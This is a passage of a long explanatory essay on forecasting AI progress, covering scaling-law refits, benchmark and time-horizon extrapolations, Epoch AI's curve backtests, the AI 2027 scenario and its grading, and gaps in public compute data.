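*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) offers another explanation. It uses the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 systems at the sizes Kaplan and colleagues used, from under a thousand parameters to about 1.5 billion, and counts parameters as they did, leaving out the table that turns tokens into numbers. The simulated systems gave almost the same exponent as the 2020 law. If this explanation is right, the 2020 law described small systems well but failed when developers extended it to systems a hundred times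 larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that switching to the newer rule was equivalent to using 1.75 times the compute at the scale of GPT-2 and four times at the scale of PaLM, a Google system from 2022.

The Chinchilla constants also needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the fitting software had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded too heavily. The original fit implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the refit gives about 20, the ratio Chinchilla itself used. The original paper also reported that the exponent for how the best number of parameters grows with compute was between 0.454 and 0.455. An interval that narrow would have needed about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovers the data points from one of the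 original figures and finds an interval more than forty times wider. Its central estimate is about 0.50, so the advice to scale parameters and text equally still stands.

The Chinchilla formula adds the two penalties together, which means that extra text lowers the loss by the same amount for a small system as for a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found in their experiments that growing the system and its training text together lowers the loss more than the formula predicts. They raised the sum of the two penalties to a power, $k$, before adding the floor $E$, and estimated $k$ from the runs. Setting $k$ to 1 gives the Chinchilla formula.

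On the researchers' own runs, the average error in predicting larger systems trained on more text fell from 5.17% to 0.70%, but that test had only three runs. On a larger dataset from another group, with seven such runs, the two formulas had almost equal average errors of 2.46% and 2.31%.

An error of a few per cent in predicted loss can correspond to a large error in compute. At around 10²² FLOP, the scale of those three runs, the refitted constants imply that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 5%. An error of 5.17% is therefore like being wrong about compute by a factor of ten, and an error of 0.70% is like being wrong by about 30%.

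All these laws also describe how best to reach a low training loss, which isn't always the developer's goal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that many developers now train small systems on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because small systems are cheaper to run. An outsider who assumes the split between parameters and tokens that minimizes training loss will therefore overestimate the size of such a system. Laws fitted to runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters also predict loss poorly at other ratios. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the Chinchilla formula explained on average 78% of the variation in loss at ratios it had not been fitted to, and the 2020 formula explained 50%.

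### Equally good fits, different forecasts

A scaling law can fit the data and still leave forecasts uncertain, as the original and refitted constants for the Chinchilla law show. For a system with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the original constants predict a loss of 2.531 and the refitted ones 2.530. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, they predict 1.921 and 1.974. That difference of 0.053 is as large as the reduction in loss from ten times more compute. The original constants give a lower minimum loss, $E$, but slower progress towards it, and these two differences nearly cancel for small systems.

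Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used four published sets of training runs to measure how much scaling-law forecasts can vary when fitted to the same data. They fitted the Chinchilla formula by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended the resulting curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between curves by a factor of between 14 and 146. If compute grows about fourfold a year, the predicted date for reaching that loss would vary by roughly two to three and a half years.

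Some of the spread comes from the standard method, which missed the best possible fit by 2% to 180%. A more thorough search usually narrows the range but doesn't remove the ambiguity. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit but differed by a factor of 75. They recommend that forecasters report the whole range of good fits, and they provide an algorithm to find it.

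Some long extrapolations succeed. FriendliAI's page *About Delphi* cites a 2026 post by Will Held and the Marin Community that reports scaling laws extrapolating 300× past the fit. Runs by Held and colleagues are also among the four sets in which Mlodozeniec and Frei found ambiguity. Both results can hold, because a curve can predict correctly even if the data also allowed many others.

### From loss to ability

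Even a perfect forecast of a system's loss would not be enough to predict its abilities. Loss is an average over every token in the text, and a system can lower it by getting better at spelling, punctuation or common names as well as at reasoning. Two systems with the same loss can therefore differ in what they can do. Scaling laws also don't cover the changes developers make to a system's abilities after the main stage of training.

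To predict a benchmark score from loss, a forecaster has to look at how the two moved together in earlier systems and assume the relationship will continue. The relationship can be very steep, for example when a task has ten steps, a system has the same chance of getting each one right, and one mistake ruins the answer.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting the whole task right |
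|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

If a task requires ten independent steps to all be correct, a forecaster who expects 90% accuracy per step will underestimate the score by 25 percentage points when the actual accuracy is 95%. When accuracy per step is much lower, the same error barely changes the score. Systems with 50% and 60% accuracy per step would each probably score zero on a test of 100 such tasks, so the test would not show the improvement.

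This arithmetic is central to the debate about "emergent" abilities, which small systems seem to lack entirely and larger ones have. If these are real breaks in the trend, experiments on small systems can't be used to predict them. *Agentic Large Language Models* lists emergent abilities among the phenomena that test the limits of scaling laws, along with grokking, in which a system that has only memorised its training examples suddenly learns the general rule.

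Sceptics argue that many of the sudden jumps in AI abilities come from how tests are scored. When a model gets credit only for a fully correct answer, steady progress on each step produces scores that stay flat for a long time and then climb steeply. Partial credit for each step would show the steady progress. On this view, researchers could have predicted the abilities if they had used a better measure.

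Those who think emergence matters reply that people need the whole task done. A program with nine correct lines and one broken one may not run. They also point out that a smooth measure helps forecasters only if someone finds it before the jump, and finding one afterwards is much easier. It may not be obvious how to break a task into steps, and some of the underlying skills may appear abruptly, as grokking suggests.

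The sceptics are probably right about a large share of the jumps, because all-or-nothing marking produces them even when nothing inside the system changes suddenly. But a forecaster would still need to measure accuracy on each step in small systems, know how the steps combine, and predict how accuracy will change with scale. For most tasks that people care about, nobody has done all three.

*AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, finds that benchmark scores improve fairly predictably with scale once they have risen above chance. It therefore extrapolates mainly from benchmarks on which systems have already made progress. The resulting forecasts are a minimum, because they leave out abilities that have yet to show up in the scores. They can also miss new methods. Epoch AI gives the example of reasoning systems. Researchers expected some gain from letting systems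 think for longer, but the training method that made this work produced breakthroughs on several benchmarks.

### Predicting scores from other scores

A forecaster can also use correlations between benchmark scores instead of loss. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 AI systems on 133 benchmarks, covering only 23% of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They found that two numbers per system account for most of the variation in scores. One is general capability, and the other separates systems that are relatively stronger at coding and long documents from those that are relatively stronger at competition mathematics and web research.

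BenchPress estimates an AI system's missing benchmark scores from the scores it already has. With half of each system's scores hidden, the median error was 4.6 points out of 100. BenchPress also put two systems in the right order on a benchmark 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

Predicting the scores of new releases is harder. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did this for 27 systems, using only data from earlier releases and a few of each system's own scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with no error. If a system has 25 scores and ten are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third-smallest error among the 15 scores that were actually predicted.

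BenchPress needs a system that already exists, at least one score for it, and earlier systems that resemble it. It does worse when the data contain no closely similar system, when few systems have taken the benchmark, or when no other benchmark tracks it closely. Scores are also harder to predict on benchmarks where they vary widely between systems. A forecaster looking two years ahead has no scores for the new system, so they can't use BenchPress directly. The two-number pattern still helps because it reduces forecasting 133 scores to forecasting two numbers, but the forecaster needs another way to predict those two.

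Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to predict scores before anyone runs the benchmark. They built EvalCast, a collection of 2,290 results from research papers, each with a written description of the task and the test conditions. They removed dataset names and scores from the descriptions, then had an AI system predict how well GPT-4 or GPT-4o, two OpenAI systems, had done.

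GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points on average. Guessing the average score every time would have been off by 21 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 23 for those from 2025. Relative to that guess, GPT-5's skill was about 0.31 on the earlier results and 0.36 on the later ones. It can't have remembered the later results, because those papers came out after its training data ended. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same kind of description. They were off by 19.6 points on average, against 21.7 for the average-score guess, a skill of only 0.10.

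GPT-5 was more useful for ranking tests by difficulty. When two versions of a test differed only in their subset of questions, it predicted which would be harder much better than chance, and it did best when the gap was large. That could help a researcher decide which benchmark to build first. But it's a weak basis for forecasting AI progress, because GPT-5 was predicting results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it already had a great deal of information about both. Errors tended to be higher for mathematics and instruction following, and lowest for multilingual tests.

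### Reinforcement learning and time to think

The laws above leave out two later sources of capability. One is reinforcement learning, in which a system attempts many problems and training reinforces the successful attempts. The other is letting a system write more reasoning before it answers.

According to Epoch AI, extra compute for reinforcement learning makes reasoning systems more capable. Outsiders know much less about how capability grows with compute. OpenAI's few published charts suggest a rule of thumb that raising a benchmark score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. If scores follow an S-curve, each tenfold increase in compute would double the odds of success, raising the score from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%.

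The same charts suggest that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves results about as much as letting the system write three times as many tokens per answer. At that rate, 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning would bring the same gain as 100 times as many tokens.

No good public evidence shows that these relationships are as regular as the laws for pretraining (the main stage of training). Pretraining laws are based on hundreds of runs designed for the purpose, and they predict loss, which falls smoothly. The rules for reinforcement learning are based on a handful of systems from one company, and they predict benchmark scores, which have a minimum and a maximum. Companies may have better laws that they keep private. Even pretraining curves that fit the data equally well can diverge widely when extended, so a line through a few points on a chart is not enough to support a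 long-range forecast.

### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula requires more text for every increase in compute, and the supply is limited. Epoch AI estimates that people have produced between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public text. The training data of leading language systems has grown 2.7-fold a year, and at that pace a single training run could use the whole stock before 2030. The tenfold uncertainty about the size of the stock shifts that date by only about 2.3 years, because training data would grow tenfold in that time.

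With the refitted constants, a training run at the best split would need 10¹⁴ tokens at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Suppose a developer reaches that point, finds no more text, and puts all further compute into parameters. The next tenfold increase in compute would remove 28% of the reducible loss, compared with 34% if text were unlimited. The one after that would remove 18%, and the third only 10%. So the formula predicts a gradual slowdown after the text runs out. These figures are rough, because the formula is least reliable when a model has far more parameters than the amount of text would normally justify.

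Developers can get around the limit by training on the same text more than once. They can also use images, video and audio, which Epoch AI thinks could expand the public stock of data tenfold or more, although it isn't clear how much a token of video improves a language system. A third option is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. In early 2024 OpenAI's systems were generating around 100 billion tokens a day, or about 37 trillion a year, more than a third of the lower estimate for all public human text.

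Reinforcement learning needs much less human-made material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used tens of millions of tokens of human-made problems and answers to train its R1 reasoning system, and that the training generated trillions of tokens. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of text probably won't stop compute from growing before 2030, as long as synthetic data or other kinds of media prove useful enough.

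Scaling-law forecasts become less reliable when the kind of data changes, because the constants in a scaling law depend on the data researchers used to fit it. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work showing that the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls when the text is of higher quality. A token of synthetic mathematics may be worth more or less than a token of web text, but the formula gives them equal weight. A developer who changes the data mixture can train a new set of small systems and fit the law again, but an outsider usually doesn't know that the mixture has changed.

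## Do elaborate forecasting models beat a simple trend line?

Forecasters outside AI companies can't run scaling experiments, but they can see past AI systems' performance and release dates. The simplest forecasting model is a straight line through that record, drawn on a scale where steady progress looks straight. Forecasters have to estimate only its starting level and slope. More elaborate models let the line bend, break it into parts, or simulate the spending and research behind the progress. Each addition may capture something real, but it also gives them another number to estimate from a short record.

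### Eight curves on four measures

The most systematic comparison is in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which backtests eight curves on four measures of capability. The measures are the ECI, METR's 50% time horizon, and two that Epoch AI built, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML. In WeirdML, a system gets five attempts to submit working machine-learning code without outside tools. Epoch AI fitted the curves to the logarithm of the time horizon, so on that measure a straight line means a constant doubling time and an exponential curve means a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

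The table lists the curves from slowest to fastest growth. Time $t$ is measured in years from the first observation, and the forecaster estimates the other letters.

| Curve | Formula | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $a + bt$ | 2 |
| Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems | $a_1 + b_1t$ and $a_2 + b_2t$ | 4 |
| A line with at most one bend | the data decide whether and where it bends | 2 or 4 |
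| Line with a logarithmic boost | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | 3 |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | 3 |
| Power law | $a + b(t + t_0)^p$ | 4 |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | 3 |
| Hyperbola, which reaches infinity at $t_0$ | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | 3 |

Epoch AI repeated the backtest for each curve, adding one observation to the fitting data each time. The first fits used data up to January 2024 for the time horizon, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML, which gave every curve at least four or five points. The main score was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) over the six months after each cut-off. Epoch AI chose the six-month window beforehand, as a compromise between a useful lead time and the limited data. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by keeping only the systems that set a new record, and reached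 the same broad conclusions each time.

On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning systems and other systems predicted best. Reasoning systems began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because companies haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at a test with so few attempts and no tools. But it also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems, too little to detect a break in the trend with any confidence.

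The backtest doesn't settle how fast capability is now growing. Epoch AI checked its rankings by removing one observation, or a tenth of the data, and seeing whether a different curve ranked first. Several accelerating curves did so often enough to count as nearly as good as the winner. The curves give similar forecasts over six months, but over several years a hyperbola and a straight line give very different ones.

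The winning forecasting model also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have drawn its second line before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning system, o1-preview. The split could not have warned forecasters of the jump, but it could have helped them adapt after a few reasoning systems had appeared. There are also few independent tests, because the test periods overlap. Only two to four separate six-month periods fit between the first cut-off and April 2026, depending on the measure.

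### A one-year forecast

A single forecast shows how much a straight line can miss and still look skilful. Kwa and colleagues published their 207-day doubling time in March 2025. The leading system was then Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released on 24 February with a 50% time horizon of about 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 346 days later, so the trend line predicted

$$60 \text{ minutes} \times 2^{346/207} \approx 191 \text{ minutes},$$

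or about 3.2 hours. METR's estimate was about 12 hours, as Lee (2026) recounts in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. The horizon had doubled almost 3.6 times, and the forecast allowed for 1.7 doublings, so it missed by 1.9. A "no change" forecast would have missed by all 3.6. Scored on squared logarithmic errors, the trend line's skill relative to "no change" is

$$1 - \left(\frac{1.91}{3.58}\right)^2 \approx 0.72.$$

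That score is high, given that the actual value was nearly four times the forecast. A forecast of "no change" is easy to beat when the quantity rises twelvefold, and squaring the errors widens the gap between the two forecasts. With unsquared errors, the skill score is 0.47.

The 12-hour figure already reflects a March 2026 change in METR's calculation, which lowered the horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling. The remaining measurement error is much larger. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the system solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR little evidence for an upper limit. The trend line's skill would be 0.92 if the true value were 5 hours and 0.48 if it were 66 hours, and the forecast of 3.2 hours would be too low in either case.

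In January 2026, shortly before Claude Opus 4.6 came out, METR (2026) refitted the trend after expanding its test suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The doubling time was 131 days for systems released since 2023 and 89 days for systems released since 2024. The table applies each rate to the same starting point and extends it two years beyond Claude Opus 4.6.

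| Doubling time | Systems used in the fit | Forecast for February 2026 | Miss in doublings | Skill against "no change" | Forecast for February 2028, from 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.2 hours | 1.9 too low | 0.72 | 140 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 6.2 hours | 0.9 too low | 0.93 | 570 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 14.8 hours | 0.3 too high | 0.99 | 3,500 hours |

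The result falls between the predictions from the two later rates, but METR fitted those rates to systems released during that same year, so nobody could have used them to make a forecast in February 2025. The last column shows how much a real forecast depends on the fitting window. By early 2028 the horizon would be three and a half working weeks on the slowest rate and nearly two working years on the fastest.

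A trend line fitted to a long window uses data from more systems but averages over periods when progress ran at different speeds. A short window captures the latest speed, but it includes fewer systems, and the newest are the hardest to measure. Lee points out that nobody can tell how much of the apparent speed-up in early 2026 came from noise. The essay *METR Time Horizons* accepts the speed-up and estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. But it predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, after spending on reinforcement learning becomes a sizeable share of compute spending and can no longer grow faster than the rest. If so, the shortest window would give the worst forecast for 2028.

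Window length matters less at short lead times. GPT-5.2, the previous leader, had a horizon of about six hours and came out two months before Claude Opus 4.6. Extrapolating from GPT-5.2 with the three doubling times gives 7.3 to 9.6 hours for Opus 4.6. All three are below METR's estimate but well inside its interval, so the measurement can't be used to choose between them.

### The case for levelling off

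None of Epoch AI's eight curves approaches a ceiling, although the line with a bend could turn shallower. The case for a ceiling comes from Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, who fitted 15 leading systems from METR's data, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an S-curve:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2).$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, $d$ is the release date, and $\gamma$ is the ceiling. Growth speeds up until the horizon reaches half the ceiling, at the inflection point, and then slows. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues estimated that the inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

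Ge and colleagues also fitted a forecasting model that multiplies two S-curves, one for the base system and one for the gains from reasoning. They argue that a series of technologies can look exponential overall even if each one levels off. An S-curve grows roughly exponentially before its inflection point and is nearly flat afterwards. The product of two such curves grows at the sum of their rates while both are rising, at the second curve's rate once the first has flattened, and hardly at all once both have. Continued exponential growth therefore requires a steady supply of new technologies. Ge and colleagues estimate that base systems passed their inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattens.

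The reported fit makes the S-curve, which levels off, look better than it should. Its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the horizon itself, the scale they fitted the S-curve to. On that scale, a 10% miss on a recent system adds far more to the error than a tenfold miss on GPT-2, whose horizon is a few seconds. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, where the same percentage miss counts equally for every system. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they calculated the errors on the same data they used for fitting, and they describe their work as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

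Later measurements rule out the simple S-curve. GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection point in June 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. The curve was therefore lower than that in June, and because its ceiling is twice its June value, the ceiling had to be below about 4.6 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 starts at five hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, gives a later system, Claude Mythos Preview, a horizon of four hours at an 80% success rate, and the 50% horizon is usually several times longer.

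The two-part version is harder to test because it predicted a plateau only from mid-2026, when METR's tasks were already too short to measure the leading systems well. The best evidence comes from an 11-week METR investigation inside Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, ECI scores would flatten if the horizon plateaued, but METR found that they were rising faster.

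That is evidence from one company, and part of it concerns systems that the public can't use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, grants that progress in public systems alone could be read as unchanged except for a single step up at Claude Mythos. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's rise was catching up with competitors. But neither reading involves a slowdown. Ge and colleagues may well still be right that exponential growth depends on new technologies arriving in time. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI systems helping with the research, which could be the next such technology. In that case, Ge and colleagues' mistake was to predict when growth would plateau without allowing for a new technology.

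### Forecasting from inputs

Unlike a trend line, an input-based forecasting model needs an assumption about how much compute a given capability requires. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy with 2020 algorithms. One anchor was the computation a human brain does while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Another was all the computation nervous systems did during evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra weighted the anchors, projected falling chip prices, rising budgets and better algorithms, and estimated when the largest affordable training run would meet the requirement. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 two years later.

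A simplified version shows how the forecast depends on its assumptions. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁴ FLOP, the largest training run today uses 10²⁴, training compute grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms halve the requirement every two and a half years, a pace in the middle of the range Cotra assumed. The largest run then reaches the requirement in about 14 years. If the requirement instead falls threefold a year, the rate that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated, it does so in about nine. Raising or lowering the starting requirement by three powers of ten, a small part of a range that spans seventeen, changes the 14-year estimate by about four years.

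Readers still argue over what went wrong. In a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one side blamed a single badly estimated parameter. A reader objected that Cotra's own update had made about five changes that moved the forecast date earlier, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. The target date is still years away, so the outcome can't settle the argument yet.

### AI 2027 and its grades

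In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems automate AI research during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario was based on a forecasting model that extended the trend in METR's time horizon and allowed each doubling to take less time than the one before.

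Critics objected that this assumption mattered more than the data. They said the predicted date hardly depended on how long a task AI systems could currently do. Shrinking doubling times could have this effect. If the first doubling takes 4.25 months and each later one is 10% shorter, infinitely many doublings fit into 42.5 months. A horizon of one hour then reaches a working year of 2,000 hours in 29 months, and a horizon of one minute gets there in 35. With constant doubling times, starting from one minute instead of one hour would add 25 months instead of six. Critics also complained that the trends in the forecasting model didn't respond to limits on chips.

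Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland disputed the charge about the starting point and said superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. He later conceded that changes made in response to the criticism might move the group's median significantly. When the group replaced its forecasting model in December 2025, its predicted date for full automation of coding moved three to five years later.

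By then the scenario's predictions for 2025 were due. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared each prediction with the outcome and converted the difference into a pace, where 100% means exactly on schedule. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, which a preliminary update in July 2026 raised to about 75%. An event the scenario placed in December 2027, 32 months after publication, would happen around May 2029 at the 65% pace and in autumn 2028 at the 75% pace.

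| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue of $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A leading company valued at $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached that in October 2025 |
| Compute growth | mostly on schedule, with doubts about the largest training run |
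| AI speeding up software research | well behind schedule |

The result for METR's 80% time horizon depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory that the April 2025 forecasting model produces for a scenario as fast as *AI 2027*. But the group behind the model had mistakenly drawn a different curve on its published graph, and progress ran at only 0.66 times the pace of that one. The intended curve included the faster doublings that the 207-day trend line missed. This is evidence in favour of the model's extra structure, but weaker evidence than if the group had published that curve.

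The average hides this spread, and the blog Second Thoughts argued that it made the scenario look more accurate than it was. The AI Futures Project's own estimate put the speed-up of software research at only 17% of the prediction, and the 65% average came largely from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. A member of the group replied that company revenue, which the blog had used as a sign of real-world impact, had since overtaken the prediction. The group explained that its early-2025 estimate of the speed-up had been too high because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed developers down. The forecast therefore started from a baseline that was too high, and the group counted the same error again as slow progress.

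### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the December 2025 replacement, which joins several stages into one simulation. Compute, staff and better algorithms raise effective compute. Once effective compute passes a threshold, AI systems can do all of a company's coding. They then improve at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, until they can replace human researchers. Each stage speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster.

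The position of the first threshold is the weakest point. The group originally set it at the time horizon an AI system would need before a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that nobody knows what that horizon is, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially with effective compute, and the two answers can give vastly different dates. The group now also sets the threshold using revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and prefers the speed-up measure.

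In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the assumed doubling time of AI time horizons from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and the horizon required for automated coding from three working years (6,000 hours) to one (2,000 hours). His median forecast for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A straight trend line gives nearly the same shift. From a horizon of 12 hours, 6,000 hours is nine doublings away, or 49 months at the old rate, and 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away, or 31 months at the midpoint of the new range. That is 18 months sooner, but only about half of the change comes from the doubling time, the one of the two inputs that has been measured.

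METR then published a report on Anthropic, in which it guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model, the most aggressive in the group, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. The estimate was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the group had judged far too fast on the same measure nine months earlier. The group had moved its dates back in the December 2025 version of the model, largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and events contradicted that revision within a year.

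The group responded with several simple extrapolations and a version of its simulation that kept only the runs matching METR's estimate. All of them forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", which is roughly when a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste as a straight line | July or September 2027 |
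| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the extra speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The simulation gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and its surviving runs usually start with better research taste. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland's own median went from about 2030 to 2027. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

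The update relies heavily on the share of the acceleration that AI caused, which is uncertain. If that share were 40% instead of 80%, the speed-up would be about 1.4, not 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Anthropic had METR redact some of the most important evidence, so outsiders can't settle the question.

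Naam's larger objection is that all these forecasts predict performance on test tasks, not on real work. He calculates that on real tasks inside AI companies, AI systems succeed 80% of the time at tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the ECI and METR's tasks give figures 33 and 41 times longer, and the original *AI 2027* curve gives one more than 100 times longer. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold, because the people it timed were new to each project. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, performance on real work would lag the forecasts by five doublings, or about 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam argues that the gap is growing, since OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October 2026. If so, even a correct forecast of the time horizon would give too early a date for AI taking over the work. His OpenAI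 figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests, though he says the broad conclusion doesn't depend on it.

### What the extra structure buys

A forecasting model with several parts predicts the parts as well as the total, so a surprise can show which assumption failed. When the 207-day line fell 1.9 doublings short, the line could not show whether compute, algorithms or measurement was responsible. When METR reported a speed-up to which the AI Futures Model had given less than a 4% chance, the group knew which part of the model to check and had a reason to change its forecast before much of a new trend had formed. Separating reasoning systems from the rest gives a similar signal with only two extra numbers.

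But elaborate models rely on assumptions that past data can't settle. Ge and colleagues' two-part forecasting model estimates six numbers for the growth curves from 15 systems, and only the latest few systems provide evidence about reasoning. The AI Futures Model needs a value for the time horizon at which coding becomes fully automated, which nobody can observe until it happens. Keeping only the few simulation runs that were right about November 2026 doesn't solve this, because a run can be right about one date for the wrong reasons. Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent teams challenge the assumptions of influential forecasting models and compare the models' predictions with outcomes, as climate modellers do.

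For forecasts up to a year ahead, the evidence favours a straight line refitted after each clear break in the trend, with a wide margin of error to allow for the next break. Epoch AI's two-line version beat a single line on three of four measures, and no input-based forecasting model has achieved a comparable result on data that wasn't used to fit it. Longer forecasts need an estimate of whether the inputs will keep growing, which a line through past results can't provide. The November 2026 forecasts offer a first, rough comparison, because the filtered simulation's median is months earlier than any of the simple extrapolations. Both kinds of forecast assume that no one deliberately slows AI development.

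## Would more and better data improve forecasts of AI progress?

Epoch AI's comparison of eight growth curves had at most four independent test periods, and removing a single observation sometimes changed which curve came first. More data should help with a record that short, but how much depends on which data forecasters lack. Costa (2026) set out to predict when AI systems would reach certain milestones, found that the public record couldn't support the calculation, and published an audit of the record instead, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. The paper is a single-author preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, though Costa released its data and code.

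### Seven systems out of 62

The audit covers 62 AI systems through 12 August 2026. Of these, 27 are closed, meaning the developer keeps the trained parameters private, and 35 are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters. An input-based forecasting model needs training compute and a capability score for the same systems. Costa found a compute estimate for 43 systems and a METR time horizon for 26, but only seven systems had both.

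| Public data | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute estimate only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |

The systems without a compute estimate are mostly the ones forecasters care about, and they include every closed system from 2026 in the sample. Dropping them from a fit would treat compute disclosure as random, when it depends on the company, the date and whether the system is open. The seven usable systems also come from a narrow stretch of time. Even a smooth line through them can't show whether compute, algorithms, data or test conditions produced the rise.

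The count of seven partly reflects how Costa chose his sample. He picked systems that his planned analysis needed or that were historically important, and he lists four that he knows are missing. A full catalogue would contain more pairs, but it would still lack compute figures that companies have never published, and outside estimates have been shaky since 2024.

### What "1.85 effective sources" means

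Costa also counted where the numbers come from. Of 71 quantitative results in the record, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme, and only six come from peer-reviewed publications. He summarises this with the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. It squares each source's share $s_i$ and adds the squares:

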